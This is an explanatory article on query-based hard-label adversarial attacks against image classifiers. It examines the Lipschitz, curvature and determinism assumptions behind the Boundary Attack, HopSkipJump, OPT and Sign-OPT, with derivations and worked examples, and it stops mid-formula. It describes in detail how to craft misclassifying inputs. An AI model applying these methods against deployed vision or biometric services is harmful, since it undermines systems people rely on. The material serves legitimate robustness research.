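# Lipschitz continuity, bounded curvature and deterministic outputs: the assumptions behind local decision-boundary attacks

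## Attacking a classifier that returns only a label

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose settings come from training on labelled examples. A local decision-boundary attack looks for a small change to one image that makes the classifier err. The attacker submits altered copies of the image, one at a time, and learns only the class name returned for each. The attack uses those answers to locate the surface that separates right labels from wrong ones near the image, then moves along it towards the point where the change is smallest.

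An attacker can locate a decision boundary from yes-or-no answers only if the boundary is fairly regular and the answers are reliable. These attacks therefore assume that the classifier is Lipschitz continuous, that the boundary has bounded curvature, and that the classifier's outputs are deterministic.

### Scores, labels and adversarial examples

A classifier scores every class and picks the one with the highest score. Many classifiers rescale the scores into probabilities that add up to one, which doesn't change their order. A hard label is the name of the winning class, without any scores or probabilities. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) notes that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often return only the hard label to outside users.

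An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the case of a network that correctly recognises a tiger cat and then, after a tiny and specific change to the pixel values, returns "bus". The usual measure of "slightly" is the ℓ2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, treated as long lists of numbers:

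$$\|x' - x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 pixel values, so it is a point in a 150,528-dimensional space. If the values run from 0 to 1 and each one changes by 0.01, which few people would notice, the ℓ2 distance between the original and changed images is about 3.9.

Researchers test these attacks mostly on convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and, in recent years, on Vision Transformers. A CNN slides small filters across the image, so each number in its first layer depends on one small patch, and later layers combine these local results into larger patterns. One of the small CNNs that Brendel and his co-authors attacked had four such filter layers, two pooling layers that shrink the picture, and two final layers that connect every input to every output. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches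 and turns each into a list of numbers. Its layers then mix the lists through "attention", which computes the mixing weights from the lists themselves and lets any patch influence any other from the first layer on. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, name a Vision Transformer and ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, as example targets.

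### The score margin and the decision boundary

Let F_c(x) be the score of class c at input x, and let c₀ be the label of the original image. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, define the quantity that an untargeted attack tries to make positive:

$$S(x) = \max_{c \neq c_0} F_c(x) - F_{c_0}(x)$$

The score margin S(x) is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. Suppose a classifier gives an image 0.70 for tiger cat, 0.20 for bus and 0.10 for everything else. Then S = 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50, and the label, tiger cat, is right. If a change to the image brings the scores to 0.42 for tiger cat and 0.45 for bus, S rises to +0.03 and the label changes to bus, which is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where S(x) = 0 and the label changes.

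A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label. The margin for a targeted attack is the target class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The target's region is only part of the region of wrong labels, and it can be hard to reach at all. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drew a random target class for each correctly classified image and moved the image in a direction derived from another image, raising or lowering every pixel value by the same amount. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, directions derived from unrelated images reached the target class in 0.5% of cases, and directions derived from an image of the target class reached it in 10%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the figures were 21% and 39%.

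An attacker who could see S would have a fairly easy time, because a small change to the image would raise or lower S slightly, showing whether the change helped. With a hard label, the attacker sees only the sign of S. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le et al., 2018) describes the result as a step function, flat almost everywhere with a sudden jump at the boundary. A query deep inside either region gives no information about which direction to move. All the useful local information is near S = 0, so the attacks go there first and stay there.

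### The common loop

*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) observes that most hard-label attacks repeat three steps: find a point on the boundary, estimate the normal vector there (the direction perpendicular to the boundary), and use it to move to a better point. HopSkipJump is a standard example.

The attack needs a wrongly labelled starting point, which can be any distance from the original image. Random noise usually works for an untargeted attack, and a targeted attack can use any image that the classifier already places in the target class. The attack then bisects the line between the original image and the starting point. Each step queries the midpoint of the current interval, which replaces the far end if its label is wrong and the near end if its label is right. Ten queries shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024, so a gap of 50 units becomes less than 0.05. If the line crosses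 the boundary more than once, bisection finds one of the crossings, but not necessarily the nearest.

From the boundary point x the attack sends out random probes. It draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length one, queries the points x + δu_b, where δ is a small probe radius, and records φ = +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the original label. Then it averages:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

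If the boundary is flat at this scale, every probe with a wrong label points towards the wrong side, and every probe with the original label points away from it. The factor −1 reverses the second group, so every term has a positive component along the normal vector. The sideways components point in all directions and largely cancel.

Random probes give only a partly accurate estimate of the boundary's normal vector. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the expected accuracy of a closely related estimate, and the same calculation holds for probes around a point on a flat boundary. With q mutually perpendicular random probes in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction averages roughly √(2q/πd), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 a right angle. Two hundred probes give about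 0.20 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image and about 0.03 for a 224 by 224 one. Normal-vector attacks therefore need many queries, and many of them restrict the probes to a subspace of far fewer dimensions, typically smooth, low-frequency patterns.

In the last operation, the step, HopSkipJump moves from x along the estimated normal, further into the wrongly labelled region, and then bisects back towards the original image. Moving away first lets the bisection end at a boundary point closer to the original. Suppose a flat boundary lies 3 units from the original image at its closest, and x is on the boundary 4 units to the side of that closest spot, so it is 5 units from the original (√(3² + 4²)). A step of 3 units along the normal leads to a point 6 units out and 4 to the side. The straight line from there back to the original meets the boundary halfway, at 3 units out and 2 to the side, which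 reduces the distance from 5 to about 3.6. Repeating the loop shrinks the sideways offset further. The loop stops reducing the distance when the line from the original image to the boundary point is parallel to the normal vector. The attack is local in the sense that this point is the closest one in its neighbourhood, but another stretch of the boundary may be closer.

### From the Boundary Attack to 2026

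The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, published in December 2017 and presented at ICLR in 2018, was the first hard-label attack that worked on large networks and natural images without a substitute model. From a wrongly labelled point, it tries a random sideways step at constant distance from the original image. If the label stays wrong, it tries a small step towards the original image. It keeps only the steps that leave the label wrong, and it never estimates the boundary's normal vector. Where the boundary is approximately flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of such steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the step.

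The method is simple, but it found very small changes. On 250 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues report a median squared change of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel value. Two attacks with full access to the network's gradients, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, reached 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. However, the method needed many queries, on the order of a million per image by Maho and colleagues' estimate. They estimate tens of thousands for HopSkipJump and thousands for its successor GeoDA, and they designed SurFree to work with fewer than one thousand. This decline is a rough trend, because the papers behind these figures did not all stop at the same distance from the original image. According to Maho and colleagues, bisection and estimates of the normal at a boundary point were in use well before attacks on neural networks. Researchers used both when trying to strip hidden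 watermarks from images, in work that goes back to 1997.

A second family of attacks searches from the original image for the direction θ in which the boundary is nearest. Ma and colleagues call these ray-search attacks, and call the first family boundary-search attacks because they travel along the boundary. A ray-search attack minimises the ray distance g(θ), which is the distance from the original image to the first wrong label in direction θ. Unlike a label, g(θ) is a number that usually changes gradually as θ turns, so the attacker can use ordinary numerical optimisation. OPT, the attack of Cheng and colleagues, introduced this formulation in 2018. However, computing each value of g requires a whole bisection, and the later attacks in the family are largely attempts to avoid this.

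Both lines of work are still active. Khine and co-authors follow the boundary in the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a network that encodes images into short lists of numbers and decodes them again, while Yuan and colleagues search over rays, with budgets of 500 to 5,000 queries. Much recent work focuses on how the attack starts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, argue that earlier work concentrated on refinement and left the choice of the first direction mostly to chance. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) adds that the start needs its own methods because the shape of the boundary around the current point is of little help while that point is still far from the original image. The geometric assumptions become more useful once the attack is close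 to that image.

### Where each assumption enters

Lipschitz continuity means that the classifier's scores change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs, so a query at one point gives information about nearby points. The random probes depend on this, because if scores could change by any amount over tiny distances, the labels of two hundred probes would be unrelated to one another.

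Bounded curvature means that the boundary nowhere bends more sharply than a sphere of some fixed radius, so a plane approximates it well over short distances. Averaging probes and stepping along the normal both rely on this approximation. So does the Boundary Attack's rule for setting its step length, because shortening the step restores the expected half-and-half split only if the boundary is nearly flat at small enough scales.

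A deterministic classifier always gives the same input the same label, so a single query shows which side of the boundary a point is on. Every part of the loop relies on this. Bisection is the most vulnerable to inconsistent labels because it permanently discards half of the remaining interval after each answer.

Papers usually state these conditions separately, in the form each argument needs. Chen and colleagues assume that the gradient of S changes at a bounded rate, which is a stronger condition than Lipschitz continuity of S itself, and Cheng and colleagues place a similar condition on g. The convergence result in *GeoDA* requires bounded curvature. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, assume a locally flat boundary. *CGBA* (2023) exploits low curvature in untargeted attacks but switches to a separate variant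 where curvature is high. Duwe, Münz and Hoos, in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, object that attacks built on geometric assumptions do worse on networks whose boundaries don't have the expected shape. They use a general-purpose evolutionary search instead, though it still treats each returned label as final.

Papers often assume determinism without stating it. Chen and colleagues write the attacker's information as a function φ(x), and Yuan and colleagues write the classifier as a function f(x). This notation implies determinism because a function has one value for each input. In 2017, Brendel and colleagues noted that random elements inside a network severely impede attacks that estimate gradients from scores, and suggested that attacks based on labels alone had the potential to cope much better. However, the defence they list as broken is defensive distillation,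 a training method that adds no randomness to the network's answers.

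## What Lipschitz continuity requires, and of which function

Lipschitz continuity limits the change in a function's output to a fixed multiple, L, of the change in its input. The smallest L that works throughout a region is the function's Lipschitz constant there. Papers on hard-label attacks rely on conditions of this kind for the scores, the gradient of the scores, the boundary and the ray distance. Most of these four conditions don't follow from one another.

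A classifier's label can't be a Lipschitz function of its input. If two images 0.001 apart lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and a change of label counts as a change of 1, the output changes by 1,000 times as much as the input. Moving the images closer raises this ratio without limit. More generally, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out, every Lipschitz function is continuous, so a function that jumps between class names can't be Lipschitz. The paper therefore uses "Lipschitz classifier" to mean one whose scores are Lipschitz.

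### Four conditions with one name

The gradient ∇S is the vector that points in the direction in which the score margin S rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. The four conditions are:

- Lipschitz scores: $|S(x)-S(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$ for any two inputs in the region.
- Lipschitz gradient: $\|\nabla S(x)-\nabla S(x')\| \le M\,\|x-x'\|$.
- Lipschitz boundary: near each boundary point, after a suitable rotation of the axes, the boundary is a graph $t = h(v)$ with $|h(v)-h(v')| \le K\,\|v-v'\|$. Here t is one coordinate of the image and v stands for all the others.
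- Lipschitz ray distance: $|g(\theta)-g(\theta')| \le G\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$ for directions of length one.

A Lipschitz gradient implies Lipschitz scores as long as the region is bounded. Two images with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most √150,528, or about 388, apart. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant M, it can't differ between them by more than about 388M. The gradient is therefore bounded, which makes the scores Lipschitz. The implication can fail on an unbounded region. For example, the gradient of x² is 2x, which is Lipschitz but grows without limit, so x² is not Lipschitz over all real numbers.

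The converse fails even on a small region. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The score margin uses the highest score among the wrong classes, so its gradient also usually jumps where the highest-scoring wrong class changes, for example from bus to lorry, even if every individual score is smooth.

### What Lipschitz scores guarantee

Lipschitz scores keep the boundary away from any image with a large margin. If p is a boundary point, then S(p) = 0, so

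$$|S(x)| = |S(x)-S(p)| \le L\,\|x-p\| \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \|x-p\| \ge \frac{|S(x)|}{L}.$$

If |S(x)| = 3 and L = 6, the boundary is at least 0.5 from x, so no shorter change alters the label. Brau and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, which adds a factor of √2 to the denominator for ℓ2 distance. The margin S is one score minus another, and the two can move in opposite directions, so S can change up to √2 times as fast as the list. If 6 were the constant of the list, the guaranteed radius would be 3/(6√2), or about 0.35.

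The true distance to the boundary may be much larger, because L reflects the steepest slope anywhere in the region. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) divides the margin by the length of the gradient at the image itself. If that length is 2, the result for the same image is 1.5. This is the exact distance if S is linear and an estimate otherwise, whereas the Lipschitz radius guarantees that the boundary is at least 0.5 away.

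A hard-label attacker can compute neither number, since the classifier reveals neither S nor its slope. The condition instead helps the attack through bisection. Continuity ensures that S passes through zero between a correctly labelled point and a wrongly labelled one, and the Lipschitz bound ensures that the scores are nearly tied once the interval is short. With L = 6 and an interval of 0.05, the margin at either end is at most 0.3 in absolute value.

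However, Lipschitz scores do not limit the shape of the boundary. For any closed set A, however jagged, let dist(x, A) be the distance from x to its nearest point in A. One way to reach A from x is to go first to x′ and then to the point of A nearest x′, so dist(x, A) ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + dist(x′, A). The same holds with x and x′ swapped. The distance function therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and it is zero exactly on A.

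This function is never negative, so by itself it doesn't produce a change of label. To get one, we can choose any region to be wrongly labelled and let S(x) be the distance to the region's edge, counted as positive inside and negative outside. For two points on the same side, the argument above still applies. For two points on opposite sides, the line segment between them crosses the edge, so their distances to the edge add up to no more than the segment's length. S therefore also has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

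Now let the region be a Koch snowflake, a shape whose outline zigzags at every scale and has no tangent anywhere. The radius |S(x)|/L equals the true distance to the boundary, which is the best the Lipschitz condition can guarantee, and bisection still finds the outline. But the outline has no normal vector for an attack to estimate. Averaging random probes still produces a direction, but it depends on the probe radius δ and generally doesn't converge as δ shrinks. Requiring a steep slope at almost every point wouldn't exclude this case because, as Brau and colleagues note, the gradient of a distance function has length exactly 1 almost everywhere. The snowflake's margin lacks a gradient that varies continuously up to and across the boundary.

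### When the boundary has a normal vector

By the implicit function theorem, if S is continuously differentiable near a boundary point p and its gradient at p isn't zero, then the boundary near p is the graph of a differentiable function, and the gradient at p is normal to the boundary.

A Lipschitz gradient turns this into numbers. Suppose that the gradient at p has length 2 and that M = 4. Within 0.1 of p, the gradient can change by at most 0.4. Moving along the normal therefore raises S by at least 1.6 per unit of distance, so S crosses zero at most once on each line parallel to the normal. Moving sideways changes S by at most 0.4 per unit. The crossing point can then shift along the normal by at most 0.4/1.6 = 0.25 for each unit of sideways movement, which means that K is at most 0.25 and the boundary tilts by no more than about 14°. For a gradient of length b at p and a radius r smaller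 than b/M, the same argument gives

$$K \le \frac{Mr}{b-Mr}.$$

The ratio of M to b also limits the boundary's curvature.

To guarantee that the boundary is locally the graph of a function, the margin's gradient has to be non-zero there as well as Lipschitz. With two pixels x and y, the margin S = xy has a gradient with Lipschitz constant 1, but the gradient is zero at the origin, where the boundary consists of two crossing lines. No rotation of the axes turns this crossing into a graph.

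Dohmatob and colleagues state both requirements in their analysis of two-class classifiers. The first is a Lipschitz gradient. Networks with bounded weights satisfy it if their activation functions (the simple non-linear functions that each unit applies) are twice differentiable with bounded second derivatives, as sigmoid, tanh and GELU are. The second, which they call "strong gradients", is that the gradient has length at least β for at least a fraction 1 − γ of the inputs in the class under attack. They assume this rather than derive it from the architecture, though one can measure gradient lengths on held-out data. This condition concerns typical inputs, not boundary points, so it doesn't rule out a zero gradient on the boundary.

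ReLU, a common activation function, returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps at zero, so ReLU networks generally don't have a Lipschitz gradient. Dohmatob and colleagues treat these networks separately, assuming that the gradient is nearly constant within some radius of each input, and report observing this in fully trained networks. A Lipschitz boundary doesn't require differentiable scores. If S has Lipschitz constant L and rises at a rate of at least b along one fixed direction, the crossing argument gives K ≤ L/b. For example, the corner of a square has no normal vector at its tip, but viewed along the diagonal it is the graph of −|v|, which is Lipschitz with K = 1.

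### The ray distance for a plane and a disc

Even a smooth boundary can produce a ray distance that isn't Lipschitz, as two simple shapes show. In both, let θ be the angle between the ray and the shortest line from the original image to the boundary.

For a flat boundary at distance D,

$$g(\theta) = \frac{D}{\cos\theta}.$$

With D = 3, the ray distance g is 3 straight ahead, 6 at 60° and about 17 at 80°, and it grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°. Up to 60°, the slope of g never exceeds 10.4 units per radian, so g is Lipschitz on that range, but no single Lipschitz constant works for every angle below 90°.

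In high dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to the boundary's normal. The cosine of the angle between a random direction and the normal is typically about 1/√d, which is 1/388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. A typical random ray would therefore have to be over 1,100 units long to reach a flat boundary 3 units away, but no two valid images are more than 388 units apart. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting OPT with a ray aimed at an image of another class, which is certain to reach a wrong label.

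Now suppose that the wrongly labelled region is a disc of radius 3 whose centre is 5 units from the original image. The ray first meets it at

$$g(\theta) = 5\cos\theta - \sqrt{9-25\sin^2\theta}.$$

| Angle | Ray distance | Slope (units per radian) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0 |
| 30° | 2.67 | 4.0 |
| 36° | 3.44 | 16.8 |
| 36.9° | 4.00 | infinite |

At about 36.9°, where sin θ = 3/5, the ray only grazes the disc. Beyond that angle it misses, and g jumps to the distance to the next wrongly labelled region or, if there isn't one, to infinity. The ray distance g is therefore not Lipschitz, even though the scores, their gradient and the boundary all satisfy their Lipschitz conditions near the disc. If c is the centre of the disc, the margin S(x) = (9 − ‖x − c‖²)/6 has a Lipschitz gradient with M = 1/3, and the gradient has length 1 at every boundary point.

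One formula covers both shapes. Turning the ray through a small angle moves its end sideways by g times that angle. If the normal vector makes an angle ψ with the ray, the end must also move in or out to stay on the boundary, and the slope of g has size

$$\left|\frac{dg}{d\theta}\right| = g\tan\psi.$$

The slope of the ray distance g is zero where the ray is perpendicular to the boundary and infinite where it is tangent. So even when the boundary is smooth, g is Lipschitz only over a range of directions where it stays bounded and no ray comes close to tangent. The shortest ray is always perpendicular to a smooth boundary, so g is Lipschitz near the solution, but it may not be over the directions an attack searches before getting there.

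Lipschitz scores aren't necessary for g to be continuous, either. Cheng and colleagues also attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no tests on single input values. The scores of such a model change in jumps, so they have no Lipschitz constant. But g is continuous in the two-dimensional example they plot. On a tree model for handwritten digits, OPT reached an average ℓ2 change of 0.55 after about 32,000 queries. The plot doesn't establish continuity for trees in general. Their boundaries have steps, and a ray that just clears the corner of one step can run on to the next, which makes g jump.

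### What the ray-search papers prove

OPT estimates the slope of g from pairs of values. It draws a random vector u, measures g at θ and at θ + σu for a small σ, and moves θ against

$$\frac{g(\theta+\sigma u)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,u.$$

Dividing by σ magnifies any error in g. With σ = 0.005, the value used in the experiments, an error of 0.001 in each measurement can change the quotient by 0.4. Each value of g therefore needs a precise bisection. To find an interval containing that value, OPT starts from the previous ray distance and lengthens or shortens it by 1% at a time until the label changes. This is quick if g changes gradually. But if a small turn takes the ray past the edge of the disc and the next wrong label is ten times as far away, the search takes over 230 queries before bisection can start.

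The convergence theorem in the OPT paper assumes that g has a Lipschitz gradient, which is stronger than assuming that g is Lipschitz. Cheng and colleagues prove that, if the bisections are precise enough, the average squared slope of g over the run falls to ε² within a number of iterations proportional to d/ε². They add that d²/ε³ iterations are enough if g is merely Lipschitz, but they only sketch the proof. The theorem guarantees that the slope of g becomes small, not that the attack finds the closest boundary point.

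The condition on g is an assumption, and a smooth boundary is not enough to ensure it. The disc has a smooth boundary, but its ray distance has no Lipschitz gradient near the grazing angle. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that the guarantee holds as long as the boundary is smooth. They support the continuity of g with two-dimensional examples and the observation that a small change of direction usually changes g only slightly. Because g depends only on the direction of θ, not its length, it takes all its values arbitrarily close to θ = 0, so it can't be continuous there unless it is constant. Any Lipschitz condition therefore has to exclude a neighbourhood of zero.

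*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces the difference between two ray distances with its sign, which takes a single query. The attack measures g(θ) once, turns the ray slightly, and queries the point at the same distance along the new ray. A wrong label there means the new ray reaches the boundary sooner, so the turn was an improvement. The original label means the boundary is further away, provided that g is continuous and the turn is small enough. With the flat boundary 3 units away, a ray 53.1° from the normal reaches it at distance 5. Turning the ray 1° towards the normal shortens the distance to 4.89, so the query at 5 returns a wrong label. Turning it 1° away from the normal lengthens the distance to 5.12, so the query returns the original label.

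Sign-OPT needed five to ten times fewer queries than OPT in their experiments. Its convergence theorem again assumes that g has a Lipschitz gradient. It further assumes that the gradient of g stays below a fixed length at every iteration, and that the errors in the gradient estimate have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. After T iterations with Q sign queries each, the bound on the expected length of the gradient is of order

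$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt T}+\frac{d}{\sqrt Q}.$$

The second term doesn't shrink as the attack runs longer. Unless the constants hidden by the notation are very small, it becomes small only when Q is much larger than d², which is about 9.4 million for a 32 by 32 colour image. The theorem therefore guarantees little for runs with a few hundred sign queries per iteration, and the evidence for Sign-OPT at that scale is experimental.

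The ICLR 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues states the premise in its introduction: g is "locally continuous" because decision boundaries are smooth and continuous. As an argument this is incomplete, since the disc's boundary is both. The paper's appendix contains a more careful result. Let s(θ, λ) be the score margin at distance λ along the ray θ. Ma and colleagues prove that g is differentiable at a direction θ₀ if the scores are continuously differentiable, the original image has the right label, the ray reaches a wrong label at a finite distance λ₀, and the margin is changing along the ray at that point, so that ∂s/∂λ isn't zero. The gradient is then

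$$\nabla g(\theta_0) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta s(\theta_0,\lambda_0)}{\partial s/\partial\lambda\,(\theta_0,\lambda_0)}.$$

The proof uses the implicit function theorem to show that the crossing point moves smoothly as the ray turns. It then rules out an earlier crossing. On the part of the ray before λ₀, the margin stays at least a fixed amount below zero, so it also stays below zero on all rays close enough to this one.

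A grazing ray violates the last condition, because the margin touches zero there without changing to first order. Ma and colleagues call the condition "generally satisfied" unless someone constructs a function to violate it. That is reasonable for a single random direction, but any smooth, bounded region has grazing rays when seen from outside. Near those rays the denominator is close to zero and the gradient of g is very large. The theorem thus gives a derivative at each suitable direction, but not the single bound on all the derivatives that the convergence proofs need. The theorem also requires scores that are continuously differentiable everywhere, while Ma and colleagues claim this only "almost everywhere" for common architectures.

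*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, presented at AAAI 2026, describes ARS-OPT, an algorithm that adds momentum to the search. At each iteration, ARS-OPT uses earlier moves to predict a point ahead of the current direction and estimates the slope there. For an idealised version of the algorithm, the paper proves that the expected gap between the current ray distance and the shortest one shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for a variant of Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g has a Lipschitz gradient and is convex, meaning that its value midway between two vectors never exceeds the average of its values at the two.

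Convexity is a very strong assumption here, and in its ordinary sense it fails even for the flat boundary. Let the boundary be 3 units away along the first of two axes. The ray distance is 3 for the vector (1, 0) and 4.24 for (10, 10), so convexity requires at most 3.62 at their midpoint (5.5, 5), but the ray distance there is 4.05. This again happens because g does not depend on the length of θ. Writing each direction as one unit along the normal plus a sideways part v makes the ray distance 3√(1 + ‖v‖²), which is convex. Even then, convexity excludes a boundary that approaches the image in several separate places, because every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum.

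The experiments partly support the momentum method. After 10,000 untargeted queries on ImageNet, the mean ℓ2 change for a Swin Transformer was 7.21 with ARS-OPT and 9.90 with Sign-OPT. For Inception-v4, a CNN, ARS-OPT was slightly worse, at 9.30 against 8.79. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT did better on both networks.

RayS, a 2020 attack by Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu, still works where g jumps because it compares ray distances without estimating a slope. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, RayS considers only directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. It reverses the sign for one block of pixels at a time, from larger blocks to smaller ones, and keeps each reversal that shortens the ray. Liu and colleagues use the same objective in their 2026 attack. RayS is limited to untargeted attacks that measure a change by its largest effect on any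 single pixel value.

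## Whether CNNs and Vision Transformers are Lipschitz

Standard CNNs and Vision Transformers both have Lipschitz scores on the set of valid images. This holds for a CNN even if pixel values are unbounded, but for a Vision Transformer it depends on the bounds, because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. However, an attack needs scores that change gradually over the distances it moves, and a finite Lipschitz constant can be far too large to ensure that.

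### CNNs, layer by layer

Lipschitz constants multiply under composition. If one layer at most doubles the distance between two inputs and the next at most triples it, the two together increase it at most sixfold. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give the resulting bound for a network whose linear layers W₁, …, W_K alternate with activation functions of constant 1:

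$$L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_K\|$$

Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The parts of a typical CNN all have finite constants:

- A convolution is linear, so its constant is its spectral norm.
- ReLU has constant 1, because it never moves two numbers further apart.
- Max pooling over windows that don't overlap also has constant 1.
- Batch normalisation rescales each channel. At inference it uses a mean and a variance σ² stored during training, so it multiplies the channel by the fixed number γ/√(σ² + ε) and adds another fixed number. With γ = 1 and σ = 0.1, it magnifies differences about tenfold.
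- A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the constant is at most 1 plus that of the block.

A CNN made of these parts is therefore Lipschitz over all inputs, including those that aren't valid images.

### Why the product is a poor estimate

Fifty layers with spectral norm 1.5 give a bound of 1.5⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁸, on the Lipschitz constant. For an image with a margin of 10, this guarantees only that the boundary is at least about 10⁻⁸ away. That distance is far smaller than the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, one level in one pixel value, which has length 1/255, or about 0.004.

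Multiplying the layers' norms treats every layer as stretching a change by its maximum factor, but the change that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer removes. Suppose one layer subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from that pixel. Its norm is 2, reached on alternating stripes. The next layer averages each value with its right-hand neighbour. Its norm is 1, reached on uniform areas, and it removes the stripes. Together the two layers compute half the difference between pixels two places apart, which has norm 1. With 25 such pairs of layers and no activation functions, the product of the norms is 2²⁵, or about 34 million, but the true Lipschitz constant is still 1.

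Better bounds exist, but Kim and colleagues note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for fully connected and convolutional networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

A local Lipschitz constant applies only to a small region around one input. Over a ball, it is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input coordinate. Computing this norm at sampled points in the ball gives a lower bound on the maximum, and multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives an upper bound.

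Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a ResNet-56, a 56-layer CNN, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of roughly 146 per unit, so any valid Lipschitz constant for the margin near that image must be at least this large. This is only one image, but it shows that an ordinary CNN can be very steep at the distances that matter to an attack, even if it is far less steep than a product of layer norms would allow.

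### Why attention has no global constant

A token is the list of numbers that a Vision Transformer makes from one image patch. An attention layer replaces each token xᵢ by a weighted average of all n tokens, followed by a linear map V:

$$f_i = V\sum_{j=1}^{n} P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_i^\top A x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_i^\top A x_k}}$$

The matrices A and V are fixed after training. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns the scores xᵢᵀAxⱼ into positive weights that add up to one. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) shows that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2, so it doesn't cause the problem. The scores do, because each is a product of two tokens, and the slope of a product xy with respect to x is y, which can be as large as we like.

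Three tokens of one number each are enough to show the effect. Let them be t, s and −s, with A = V = 1. At t = 0 every score for the first token is zero, so all three weights are 1/3 and the first output is 0. Its slope with respect to t is

$$\frac{1+2s^2}{3}.$$

This is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it keeps growing with s, so no single constant covers every s. One factor of s arises because a larger s makes the weights shift faster as t moves away from zero, and the other because the values they shift between lie further apart.

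Kim and colleagues prove the general case the same way. When one token is zero, its attention weights are equal, so the slope of its output contains a term proportional to the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. Adding bias terms to the scores doesn't bound the slope. They also adjusted the inputs of a trained attention layer to maximise its slope, and the slope kept growing.

But the steep part is narrow. With s = 100, moving t from 0 to 0.01 raises the output from 0 to about 57.5. The output can't keep rising at that rate, because it is an average of the three tokens and can't exceed 100 while t is between −100 and 100. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves a related result for tokens of any dimension. If all the tokens grow in proportion, the local constant eventually stays below about ‖V‖√n for almost every arrangement. The exceptions include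 arrangements with a token at exactly zero.

### What restores a finite constant

A function with continuous derivatives has bounded derivatives on any closed and bounded region, so it is Lipschitz on the set of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The first layer of a Vision Transformer applies a fixed linear map to each patch and adds a fixed position vector, so bounded pixels give bounded tokens. Each later layer also receives bounded tokens. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) derives Lipschitz estimates for attention on bounded domains and cites dot-product attention as an example that is not Lipschitz on an unbounded domain.

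Layer normalisation limits the length of each token vector, regardless of the image or earlier layers. It subtracts the token's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor γ and adds a learned offset. With every γ equal to 1 and no offset, a token of 768 numbers has length at most √768, or about 27.7. As Castin and colleagues point out, attention in practice therefore receives only tokens within a radius R set by the normalisation layer's parameters.

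Normalisation can itself be very steep, because it divides by a standard deviation that may be close to zero. It turns the token (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1), magnifying it a thousandfold. To keep the factor finite, implementations add a small number ε to the variance before taking the square root. Kim and colleagues then obtain a Lipschitz bound for the largest change in any one entry:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\;\max_d|\gamma_d|\;\frac{D^2-2}{D}$$

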